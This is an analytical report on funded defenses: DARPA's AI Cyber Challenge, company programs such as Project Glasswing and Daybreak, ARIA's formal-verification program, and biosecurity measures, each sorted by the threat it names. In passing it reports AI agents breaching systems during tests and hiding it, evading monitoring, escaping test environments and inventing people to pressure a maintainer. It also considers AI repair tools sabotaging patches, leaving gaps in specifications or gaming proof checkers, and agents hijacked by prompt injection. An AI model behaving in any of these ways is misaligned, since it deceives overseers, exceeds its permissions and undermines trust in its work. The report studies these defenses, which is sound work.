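The analysis isn't fully independent, because its authors include Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, and employees of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organize the contest. But they also report the winner's failures, including its absence from every challenge based on one Java project.

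They also measured how hard the flaws were to find and patch by running simpler tools under ideal conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63. Two basic coding agents, given the crash proofs in advance, correctly patched 33 and 31. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models still helped, since the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly in recent changes where the model had a hint where to look.

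The main weakness was that some patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong. Human reviewers rejected 38% of the passing patches from one of the two basic agents and 46% from the other. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by ending an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others changed the program's behavior in ways no test covered. One introduced a memory leak, and another left part of an encoding routine that could never run.

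The finalists mostly did better than these agents. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, as were 79% of Trail of Bits', 32% of Theori's and 23% of those from the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain. The last two scored low largely because each sent bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. The basic agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The limits of testing are harder for better models to overcome, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. That is why other programs fund formal verification instead.

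### The tools after the contest

The winning code was public, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams" because each depended on contest cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. Trail of Bits had separately released a version for laptops. Chin and colleagues, some of whom had competed on Team Atlanta, built a common framework to make the systems usable elsewhere. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, adopted the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

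DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who applied their systems to important software, and paid out $830,000. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste reports that one finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, later found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36.

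Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Some trusted their own security staff, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, through a project with the US health department. It had to build an entirely new system for that work because device software often comes without readable source code.

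The real flaws from the final also exposed a problem with DARPA's definition of a vulnerability, which was anything that lets an input crash the program through a harness. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, did not regard some of the crashes as security problems, because they warn users in their threat model to expect errors of any type when the library processes a document. Without a project's threat model, a system can't determine which crashes the maintainers would consider security problems.

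### Whom the contest was meant to stop

DARPA describes the attackers as people. In announcing the results, it warns of "malicious cyber actors" who exploit vulnerable software. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the final, Carney describes constant attacks by "nation states and 'unsophisticated' cyber actors". Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office in charge, mentions Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that the US government attributes to China.

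ARPA-H is concerned with criminals who attack hospitals. Its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* cites a 300% rise in "health care ransomware attacks" over a decade. In these attacks, criminals lock an organization's data and demand payment, which can force hospitals to send patients elsewhere.

The contest is classed under human misuse of AI because of a remark by DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, that existing ways of repairing software are too slow, "especially as adversaries use AI to amplify their exploits". Winchell presents the contest's technology as the answer, which ties the funded work to attackers who use AI. The classification depends on this remark because hackers broke into hospitals long before language models existed, so such attacks don't automatically involve misuse of AI. A reader who finds one sentence too little evidence could call the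 threat unspecified, but nothing in DARPA's or ARPA-H's account of the contest would support classing it under misaligned autonomous AI.

The tested threat differed from the named one. It consisted of planted flaws and any real ones already in the code. Organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modeling them on old bugs. No one tried to break into a running system, steal anything or get around a patch while the defenders were responding.

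Rival teams were the closest thing to an opponent in the competition. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that one team's proof could defeat another team's patch and lower its accuracy. But the teams were looking for flaws in the original code, not studying each other's repairs to break them. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, systems did attack one another's software. Zhang and colleagues suggest reviving that kind of contest, with systems attacking competitors' patches.

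The contest measured bugs but had no opponent to spend time working on them. This matters because much of an attacker's danger comes from persistence. Carney himself makes this point, adapting a magician's remark about magic to say that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug on which someone has spent more time than anyone would expect.

DARPA also gave no sign of suspecting the AI that did the repairs. To keep the competition fair, the rules forbade "malicious patches", restricted internet access and provided for audits after the final, though these measures would also be useful for controlling an untrustworthy model. A patch counted as malicious if it added new functions or tried to score without fixing anything, for example by hiding a crash from the sanitizer. No trial tested whether a system would deliberately leave a flaw in place or add a new one.

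### What a patch stops

A patch works regardless of who the attacker is. Once the path-cleaning code in Commons Compress is fixed, the disguised path fails whether a criminal, a spy or an AI agent sends it. Automated repair therefore incidentally protects against a misaligned AI that tries to break in from outside through a software flaw. This protection could be substantial, because AI agents have already broken into outside systems during tests.

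The contest's work on incoming changes might also help catch malicious code written by a person or an AI before a project accepts it. Some of the planted flaws were backdoors, hidden ways in that an attacker adds on purpose, and an agent tried to contribute similar code to a public project in July 2026. The contest's backdoors were easier to find and fix than real ones, though. Zhang and colleagues note that several carried a telltale label and needed only deletion. The contest's definition of a flaw would also have excluded code that quietly copied passwords if it never caused a crash.

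Patches protect only the machines that install them. Hospitals and utilities often run customized equipment that they can't patch or can't easily test patches on. An attacker can still get into a fully patched system by using a stolen password or persuading an employee to grant access. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, lists excessive permissions and weak authentication alongside software bugs. Those two weaknesses matter even more when an AI agent already has its own account.

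The repair system can also be a source of danger. It reads code from strangers and proposes changes to software that millions of people may use. It might make a mistake, obey instructions that an attacker hid in the code, or sabotage a repair to pursue its own goals. The contest offers evidence only about mistakes, but patches that accidentally introduced new bugs passed the automatic checks, so a deliberate bug of the same kind could pass them too. Careful human review might catch it, as it caught the accidental ones, but Zhang and colleagues needed two person-weeks to review the output of two simple agents on 63 flaws.

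### Company programs in 2026

AI companies now spend far more on this kind of defense than DARPA offered in prizes, mostly by giving away access to their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic started *Project Glasswing* (2026), a program for companies and nonprofits that maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

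Anthropic's documents on Project Glasswing describe the threat as people misusing powerful AI models. The company names state-sponsored attackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, as well as cybercriminals, and worries that models as capable as Mythos Preview will soon reach people who won't use them safely. In June 2026, it added about 150 organizations to the project's original 50 or so. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that other companies would have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

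A smaller program, the Defender Advantage Fund, followed in August and offers $35 million in credits to organizations that help secure open-source software. Anthropic again names "malicious actors" in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) and explains that the risk is greatest when a user has direct access to the model. Many defenders will therefore receive only the model's results, such as a suggested patch, through another company's product, which limits users' ability to misuse the model. Anthropic says that it and its partners also check that the model stays within its intended scope, but describes these checks as a way to prevent abuse.

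OpenAI's program is the largest. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support, and aimed for defenders to use it within about six months (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The program prioritizes US organizations with small security budgets, including water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks. They can use OpenAI's models to review old code, investigate suspicious activity, and write and test repairs. Defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak, the service behind the program.

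OpenAI's $1 billion is more than 30 times the $29.5 million in prizes that DARPA planned for its contest, but the two are hard to compare. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the money as credit for OpenAI's own products, so the cost to OpenAI may be well below $1 billion. Credits can also run out quickly. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which offers a free alternative and so has a stake, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 having Claude search its code and learn little.

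OpenAI says Daybreak is a response to "AI-enabled cyber attacks", and it wants defenders to find weaknesses "before attackers do". The program therefore falls under human misuse. OpenAI also had reason to consider misaligned AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that an OpenAI agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July and tried to hide what it did. On the day OpenAI announced Daybreak, it also introduced a model that it says sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. The Daybreak announcement doesn't mention the breach or the new model's behavior.

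The August open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, comes slightly closer to addressing misaligned AI. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the letter appeared amid concern about AI models that had escaped their test environments and breached several organizations. The signatories ask AI companies to make the identities of AI agents "traceable and accountable", which would help investigators determine whether an agent had been hijacked, had made a mistake or was acting on its own. But the letter doesn't specify which of these threats the measure is meant to address, and it commits no money. Its request that governments "impose costs on attackers" makes sense only for attackers who can be punished.

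| Program | Resources | Attacker the funder names | Named threat | Tested threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in planned prizes | Hostile states, criminals and others who exploit software | Human misuse | Planted and real flaws, with no attacker |
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | State-sponsored attackers and cybercriminals | Human misuse | Real flaws, with no attacker |
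| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Malicious actors | Human misuse | No trial described |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in subsidized access and support | Attackers who use AI | Human misuse | No trial described |

Anthropic's repair product, Claude Security, scans a customer's code and suggests patches, but unlike in the contest, a person must approve each patch before it takes effect. This offers some protection against bad patches, whether accidental or deliberate, but it depends on people who are already short of time. Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. As the model works faster, reviewers have less time for each patch and can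 more easily miss a bad one.

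## Formal verification: how ARIA's Safeguarded AI changed its target

DARPA's contest relied on tests to check its patches. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. ARIA, the British research agency, has backed a program based on this method, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. The program began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. ARIA first planned to use proofs to keep AI systems within safe limits. Since May 2026, the program's first application has been protecting software from attackers.

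### A specification and a proof for a water pump

Suppose a water company controls a pump over the internet through a small program called a gateway. The gateway stores the pump's speed, which starts at 0, and receives requests to raise or lower it. The engineers want the speed to stay within a safe range whatever requests arrive, so they write this specification:

after every possible sequence of requests, 0 ≤ speed ≤ 100

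The gateway adds each requested change to the current speed. If the result is between 0 and 100, it becomes the new speed. Otherwise the gateway ignores the request. The proof has two steps:

1. **The start.** The speed is 0, which is in range.
2. **Each request.** Suppose the speed is in range when a request arrives. If the gateway accepts the request, the new speed is in range, because the gateway has just checked it. If the gateway ignores the request, the speed stays as it was, which is also in range.

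The speed starts in range and no single request can take it out of range, so no sequence of requests can either. The proof covers every sequence, whereas a tester could try a million and still miss one that breaks the program.

Suppose an AI wrote both the program and the proof, and nobody knows whether to trust it. A proof checker accepts each line of the proof only if it follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. If the AI left out the check for negative speeds, by mistake or on purpose, it would have to prove something false, because a request to subtract 30 at a speed of 10 gives −20. A correct checker would reject any such proof, however convincing it looked to a person, because valid steps can't lead to a false conclusion. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The checker must itself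 be correct, so its developers keep it small enough for experts to examine closely.

### Where the assurance ends

The proof shows only that the program meets the specification, and the specification may be wrong. The pump's specification allows the speed to jump from 0 to 100 in a single request, which could burst a pipe. A gateway that ignored every request would also satisfy it, since the speed would stay at 0. The engineers could add rules against both, but they would have to anticipate the problems first. An AI that helped write the specification could leave such a gap deliberately, and the checker would not detect it because the proof would contain no error.

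The proof also assumes that the hardware won't change the stored speed unless the program tells it to. A fault that flips the first binary digit of 100 (01100100) turns it into 228. Engineers can extend proofs down to the compiled program and the processor's design, and ARIA wants teams to do this because an attacker can still target any layer below those the proof covers. The work is slow, partly because manufacturers often describe a processor's behavior only in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose.

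Finally, people make mistakes that no proof about the gateway can prevent. An engineer might connect the pump to a second network that bypasses the gateway, or give a stranger a valid login. ARIA excludes misconfiguration, social engineering, compromised suppliers and physical side channels (clues such as a chip's power use) from the attacks it hopes to eliminate. It estimates that attacks without phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, which would mean that most of the cost comes from attacks such proofs would not fully stop.

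### What proofs cost

The best evidence that verified software resists real attackers comes from HACMS, a DARPA program from about a decade ago. Its teams built formally verified components for vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood attacks by red teams. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

One of those components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. ARIA says that verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. Anthropic says 20, perhaps because it counts the work differently. At the lower figure, each person verified about 465 lines a year, and at that rate a program of a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years. It would probably take more, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the system.

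AI has made proofs much easier to produce. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which ordinary language models had to write a program for each specification and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean, a more general proof language. In October 2026, Anthropic described a far larger application in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs that prevented a proof.

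The proofs for the 123 libraries are not all as strong as the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. One of Anthropic's examples shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as they run one thread and the input stays below a set size. This property is narrower, but memory errors are among the flaws that attackers most often exploit. The project still changes what a funder can reasonably ask for, because ARIA's program initially assumed that proofs on this scale would first need years of research.

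### The gatekeeper

ARIA explains the reasoning behind each program in a document it calls a thesis. This program's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), begins by criticizing how companies test AI models. Evaluators ask a model a limited set of questions, or skilled users try to provoke bad behavior, and if nothing goes wrong the company releases the model. Neither method shows what the model would do in situations nobody tried. David Dalrymple, the program's first director, wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold in every plausible situation.

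His answer was a gatekeeper, a system that allows an AI to act only within limits that a proof covers. For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. **World model.** Engineers, with help from AI, describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics, including demand, weather and equipment. Where they can't give a probability, they can give a range of possibilities. Teams of people audit the model because everything later depends on it.
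2. **Safety specification.** The engineers state which outcomes in the world are acceptable. They might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing:

   P(injured with the AI in control, but safe if it had done nothing) ≤ p

3. **Proposal and proof.** Developers train an AI to run the grid. Another AI searches for a proof that the first one's behavior, within the world model, stays under the limit.
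4. **Gate.** A checker examines the proof. If the checks fail while the grid is running, control passes to a more cautious backup with stronger guarantees. Monitors also compare incoming data with the world model, because the proof means little if the real grid behaves differently.

This is much harder than the pump example because the grid's specification concerns people, machines and weather, not just one number inside a program. Even a perfect proof might not hold for the real grid if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple also accepted weaker evidence where a full proof wasn't feasible, including estimates that are guaranteed to become accurate only with ever more computation.

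### Which danger the first thesis named

Dalrymple mentions "rogue AIs" twice. In the fuller passage, he writes that one eventual application of AI with safety guarantees is "defending humanity against potential future rogue AIs". He doesn't define the term, but it clearly means AI systems that act against people. He also cites the warning by leading researchers and company heads that AI could cause human extinction.

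The funded work was closely tied to the same danger, which matters because a distant application alone would not be enough to classify the program. The gatekeeper was meant to restrict an autonomous AI agent, and Dalrymple wanted safety specifications to concentrate on "harm that might be caused from within the system itself". Human misuse appears mostly as a side effect to avoid. Dalrymple warned that the program's machine-learning research could help people misuse AI, and he required the organization doing it to work in secret.

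The first thesis therefore names misaligned autonomous AI more clearly than most documents published by other funders in the field. It also covers accidents, because a gatekeeper would block a dangerous action by a grid controller whether the AI had miscalculated or was defying its operators. Dalrymple doesn't separate accidents from misalignment. In his appendix, an AI project ends either "aligned" or in an "accident", so an AI that turned on its developers would count as an accident.

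He expected developers to first use gatekeepers to control their own AI systems, and then use those systems to make society less vulnerable to any rogue AI that escaped such control. The second stage resembles the resilience program that ARIA runs today, except that the threat was a rogue AI.

### Why ARIA changed the plan

A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose operators choose to use one. The plan therefore needed rival companies and governments to agree on the approach, and Dalrymple used game theory to work out when they might. In his model, two players each decide whether to use only AI with safety guarantees or to race ahead with ordinary AI. Suppose the safe path takes ten years and earns 16.9% of the usual return during that time. At his discount rate of 5.33% a year, the period after those ten years makes up about 59% of the total value, and the players keep all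 of that. They also keep 16.9% of the remaining 41%:

0.59 + 0.41 × 0.169 ≈ 0.66

Each player would give up about a third of the economic value in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. In Dalrymple's model this makes the choice a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if they expect the other to. He thought people in 2024 saw a much worse bargain, with a 30-year delay and a 3% return, under which neither player would want to cooperate. He hoped successful demonstrations would change their minds. The result depends heavily on rough assumptions, including that ordinary AI is as likely to lead to an accident as to a good outcome, so it is more useful for understanding his strategy than for predicting what companies would do.

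ARIA cut the machine-learning research first. According to the program's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had intended to award £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the abilities he wanted to fund to appear without ARIA's help. Applications were about to close, and he thought he would probably choose none of the teams. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop, he quickly agreed.

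In the same interview, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a new first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. He warned that general AI makes "more actors" capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, which describes human misuse of AI.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for gatekeepers in physical systems such as grids. ARIA explains on its current program page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the round rested on a hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", and that progress in AI had proved this wrong. If anyone can run a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper around someone else's model offers no protection from it. Making the dangerous model's likely targets harder to attack would give some protection without requiring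 the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before its launch, took over from Dalrymple as director. In the program's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she moved the £18 million to tools for modeling and proof. She also wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely" and turned to improving society's resilience instead.

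| | Dalrymple's thesis, 2024 | Ammann's thesis, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | AI agents that need restricting, and future "rogue AIs" | Attackers with growing AI abilities in hacking, whom she doesn't identify |
| Object of the proof | How an AI system behaves in the world | Software, hardware, control systems and scientific models that AI helps produce |
| Method | A gatekeeper that uses specially trained AI | Open-source tools with which ordinary AI models can write proofs on a large scale |
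| First application | Physical systems such as electricity grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Measure of success | A demonstration that outperforms existing operations, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, and a scientific consensus that guaranteed AI is feasible | Verified systems that users can compare with existing ones, and tools that other developers adopt after the program ends |
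| Agreement among AI developers | Necessary for the larger goal | Not necessary |

The largest difference is that Ammann never mentions rogue AI, though she keeps the goal of resilience. She writes of "AI's growing cyber-offensive capabilities" without making clear whether people or AI systems would direct them, so the threat can't be identified from her thesis alone.

Some of the original work continues. Of the 22 theory projects in ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* grantees, 15 are still active, including an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents. It is unclear from the project's title whether the certification is meant to guard against agents making mistakes or defying their users. Ammann also still wants proofs about control systems that contain AI, but as one of several later applications.

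### The call for proven software

The same month, ARIA published a call for cybersecurity proposals with £20 million of funding. In it, ARIA warned of a "growing population of threat actors" with sophisticated abilities and said AI was making cyberattacks cheaper. These actors are mainly people who use AI as a tool, so the threat described in the call is human misuse.

The money pays for Blue Teams, which build important software components and prove that they are secure. Each applicant has to state a threat model, the exact properties to prove, and what the proof assumes. ARIA rejects vague or inflated security claims, and proposals in which AI isn't central. It planned to fund three to six teams with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and the program page now lists eight funded projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave October 31, 2026 as the deadline for the autumn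 batch of further applications.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, a separate Red Team attacks it for one week, and everyone uses the last week to study the results and choose the next target. The Red Team can watch the whole building process, which partly makes up for having only a week to attack. But it may be testing up to five components at once, while a hostile state could spend months on one.

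The Red Team makes this a more realistic test than DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which had no such opponent. The test covers human misuse, because the team consists of people looking for weaknesses. ARIA requires them to use AI in their attacks, but doesn't ask them to let an AI choose its own goals.

The call includes six examples of components worth building, each with its own threat model. In three of them the attacker may be an AI.

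| Component | Attacker that ARIA describes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for a private network | Someone who tampers with traffic, adds an unauthorized device or takes over a legitimate one | Human misuse |
| Server for remote login (SSH) | A stranger who sends arbitrary data | Human misuse |
| Server for encrypted web connections (TLS) | Someone with full control of the network connection | Human misuse |
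| Compulsory checks on everything an AI model sends out | Possibly the model itself, after prompt injection or other hostile input | Human misuse |
| Proof checker | Any adversary, including an AI that writes proofs | Human misuse and misaligned autonomous AI |
| Restricted environment for AI agents | An agent that someone has compromised, for example by prompt injection | Human misuse |

The first three descriptions don't mention AI, so their classification relies on the call's general warning about attackers who use AI. In the output checks and the agent environment, hostile input turns the AI against its user, so these are cases of hijacking. For the proof checker, ARIA worries that an AI under pressure to produce proofs, especially during training that rewards success, will search for loopholes and submit an invalid proof that the checker accepts. This fits the definition of misaligned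 autonomous AI because the AI would, without any outsider directing it, be pursuing an accepted proof when its developers wanted a valid one.

Based on the latest documents, Safeguarded AI therefore belongs mainly under human misuse and, more narrowly, under misaligned autonomous AI. The second entry is easy to dispute, because ARIA lists the security of proof systems among four areas of particular interest but hasn't shown that any of the eight projects works on it. ARIA also mentions a project on "containing AI agents" on the program page, but doesn't explain whether it expects the agents to be hijacked or to act on their own. Counting only funded projects with a stated adversary would put the program under human misuse alone.

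The agent environment could still provide substantial protection against threats it isn't designed to address. Each agent would hold unforgeable digital permits for the files, tools and network connections it may use, and a proof would show that it can't reach anything else, whatever its reason for trying. These limits wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a file it has permission to open.

### How far the program still relies on aligned AI

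The proof checker removes the need to trust an AI's proofs, but Ammann acknowledges that the program still depends partly on how "aligned and reliable" AI models are. One of her open questions is "whether we should assume frontier models remain reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, a sound checker would still reject false proofs, but a model could put little effort into proving the most important components or suggest a specification with a gap.

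Specifications are the greater worry because they become the main thing people have to check as AI takes over the search for proofs. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. For the pump, such a tool could show that a gateway ignoring every request would satisfy the specification. But if a misaligned AI chose which cases to show, it could leave that one out.

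## Biological defenses and the adversaries their funders name

ARIA's proofs depend on people stating in advance what a program must never do. Biological defenders can't rely on a similar list of diseases, because an attacker could design a disease that isn't on it. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the US philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *The four pillars* that preparing a drug or vaccine for each likely pathogen works for natural diseases but "seems ultimately doomed against a determined adversary". He prefers defenses that work against any pathogen, such as masks and air filters.

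A mask filters the same particles whether a terrorist, a government or an AI released them. Other biological defenses, which check a customer's identity or refuse a user's request, are designed to stop human attackers. Funders pay for both kinds, and the threat they name doesn't always match the kind of defense they buy.

### From the DNA order to the vaccine

The first check comes when someone orders synthetic DNA. The manufacturer can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Refusing the order stops an attack before the attacker has the material. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that screening could help even if an AI model gave someone "terrifying instructions", because that person would still need physical supplies.

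Sequence comparison doesn't consider who the customer is, so it would treat an order from an AI like any other. The identity check relies on the customer being a real person or institution with a verifiable history, and an AI might be good at faking such a customer. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, the Mythos 5 agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer.

Screening can fail against human attackers too. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that they could exploit providers with weak screening. In *Biodefense blind spot*, Nabi describes an October 2025 finding by Microsoft researchers that AI-designed proteins could get past manufacturers' screening systems.

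Limiting access to knowledge and tools can stop an attacker at the planning stage. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous questions, use classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests) and reserve some abilities for approved users. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic keeps protein design out of general access in its most capable model. The Frontier Model Forum says such safeguards are meant to prevent "malicious actors" from misusing models that they can legitimately access. The safeguards control what passes from the model to a user. If the model itself were the attacker, it would already have the knowledge, although a classifier that reads all of its output might still flag the attack.

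RAND, a US research institute, recommended nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks in August 2026. Lead author Steph Guerra told Axios that she wants tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse, so that only legitimate scientists can use them. Tiered access could also limit what an AI knows, if its developers can't train it on the restricted data. Stopping AI agents from using specialized biological software seems harder. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) found that agents can already take the first steps with biological tools. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez et al., 2026) found that safeguards built into these tools are ineffective against today's agents.

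If prevention fails, somebody has to notice the outbreak. Most surveillance looks for symptoms or for pathogens that are already known. Metagenomic sequencing, the method SecureBio uses, reads all the genetic material in a sample and can therefore reveal an organism that nobody was looking for. Snyder-Beattie wants authorities to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. In his simplified model, infections double every three days. Nine doublings take 27 days, or roughly a month, so authorities would have to spot the pathogen when about 0.1% of people have had it:

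0.1% × 2⁹ ≈ 51%

At that rate, infections would grow almost 13-fold in the 11 days that SecureBio hopes to save between sample and result.

Sequencing works the same way whoever released the pathogen, but it may work less well if the pathogen was cleverly designed. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), adversaries can now design threats to evade surveillance meant for natural disease. Snyder-Beattie expects detection to favor defenders in the long run, because recognizing a dangerous organism should be easier for an AI than creating one. That assumes defenders have AI tools about as capable as the attacker's and can trust them, which is less certain if the attacker is an AI.

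Protective equipment and clean air work without anyone identifying the disease. Any pathogen that infects people must first enter the body, and Snyder-Beattie considers the lungs the hardest entrance to guard. People can sterilize water and surfaces, but they can't stop breathing for long. He recommends elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber masks that typically cost less than $50, last more than ten years in storage and let through no more than about 1% of particles. If the mask also filters the air its wearer breathes out, two people who both wear one get the benefit twice:

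1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

He thinks this might stop even the most contagious disease from passing between people, because a person can exhale only a limited number of particles.

In the United States, perhaps 12 to 45 million workers would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. Snyder-Beattie proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or less than about $17 each. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion. He thinks a dedicated effort could lower the price substantially, and some overseas manufacturers claim to make the respirators for less than $5.

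Respirators help only if people wear them properly and have somewhere safe to take them off. An ordinary home would be safe enough in most pandemics, but might not be if someone created mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, and they could persist in soil and dust. Buildings would then need filters, ultraviolet light or disinfecting vapors. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that a 100-fold reduction would protect people outdoors. These defenses work the same way whoever caused the outbreak, but they rely on supply chains and, in buildings, on electricity, which an attacker could target separately.

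Vaccines and drugs come last because most must be matched to a particular pathogen. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections doubled every three days without slowing, one would become more than eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow down well before that, but the potential for such rapid growth explains why Snyder-Beattie describes masks, clean air and detection as ways to buy time.

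A vaccine developed after an outbreak works regardless of who started it, but a stockpile is less reliable because an adversary who knows its contents can choose a different pathogen. Soviet weapons scientists worked on strains resistant to existing drugs, and an AI could reason the same way.

### How much AI helps people make biological weapons

Funders who connect biology with AI mostly worry about people using a model as an expert adviser. The best-known experiment gives this worry limited support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Participants with AI help had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

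Anthropic got a stronger result from a test of planning. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, according to *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, an essay by the organizers of a training program. The two findings are compatible, because a beginner with a good plan can still lack the hands-on skill to carry it out. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cited such tacit knowledge as one reason AI's contribution to biological ability is so hard to measure.

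Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. In July of that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology.

Newer models fall between Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Guerra told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

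The novice trial is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It also covers only one kind of attacker. Biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin that the field has focused too much on novices when the real danger comes from "mid-tier actors". Someone with laboratory training might benefit from advice that a beginner can't use.

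Neither experiment measured what an AI could do for its own purposes. An AI without control of a laboratory would need people to do the physical work, and the trial suggests this would be an obstacle, because in mid-2025 AI advice did not reliably make inexperienced people competent at such work. Skilled accomplices or automated laboratories would remove much of that obstacle.

### What the funders say they are defending against

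Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million for 2026 at the time of writing. Its grantees include ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for infrastructure workers, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to keep anyone from creating mirror bacteria. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a 2025 grant of $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

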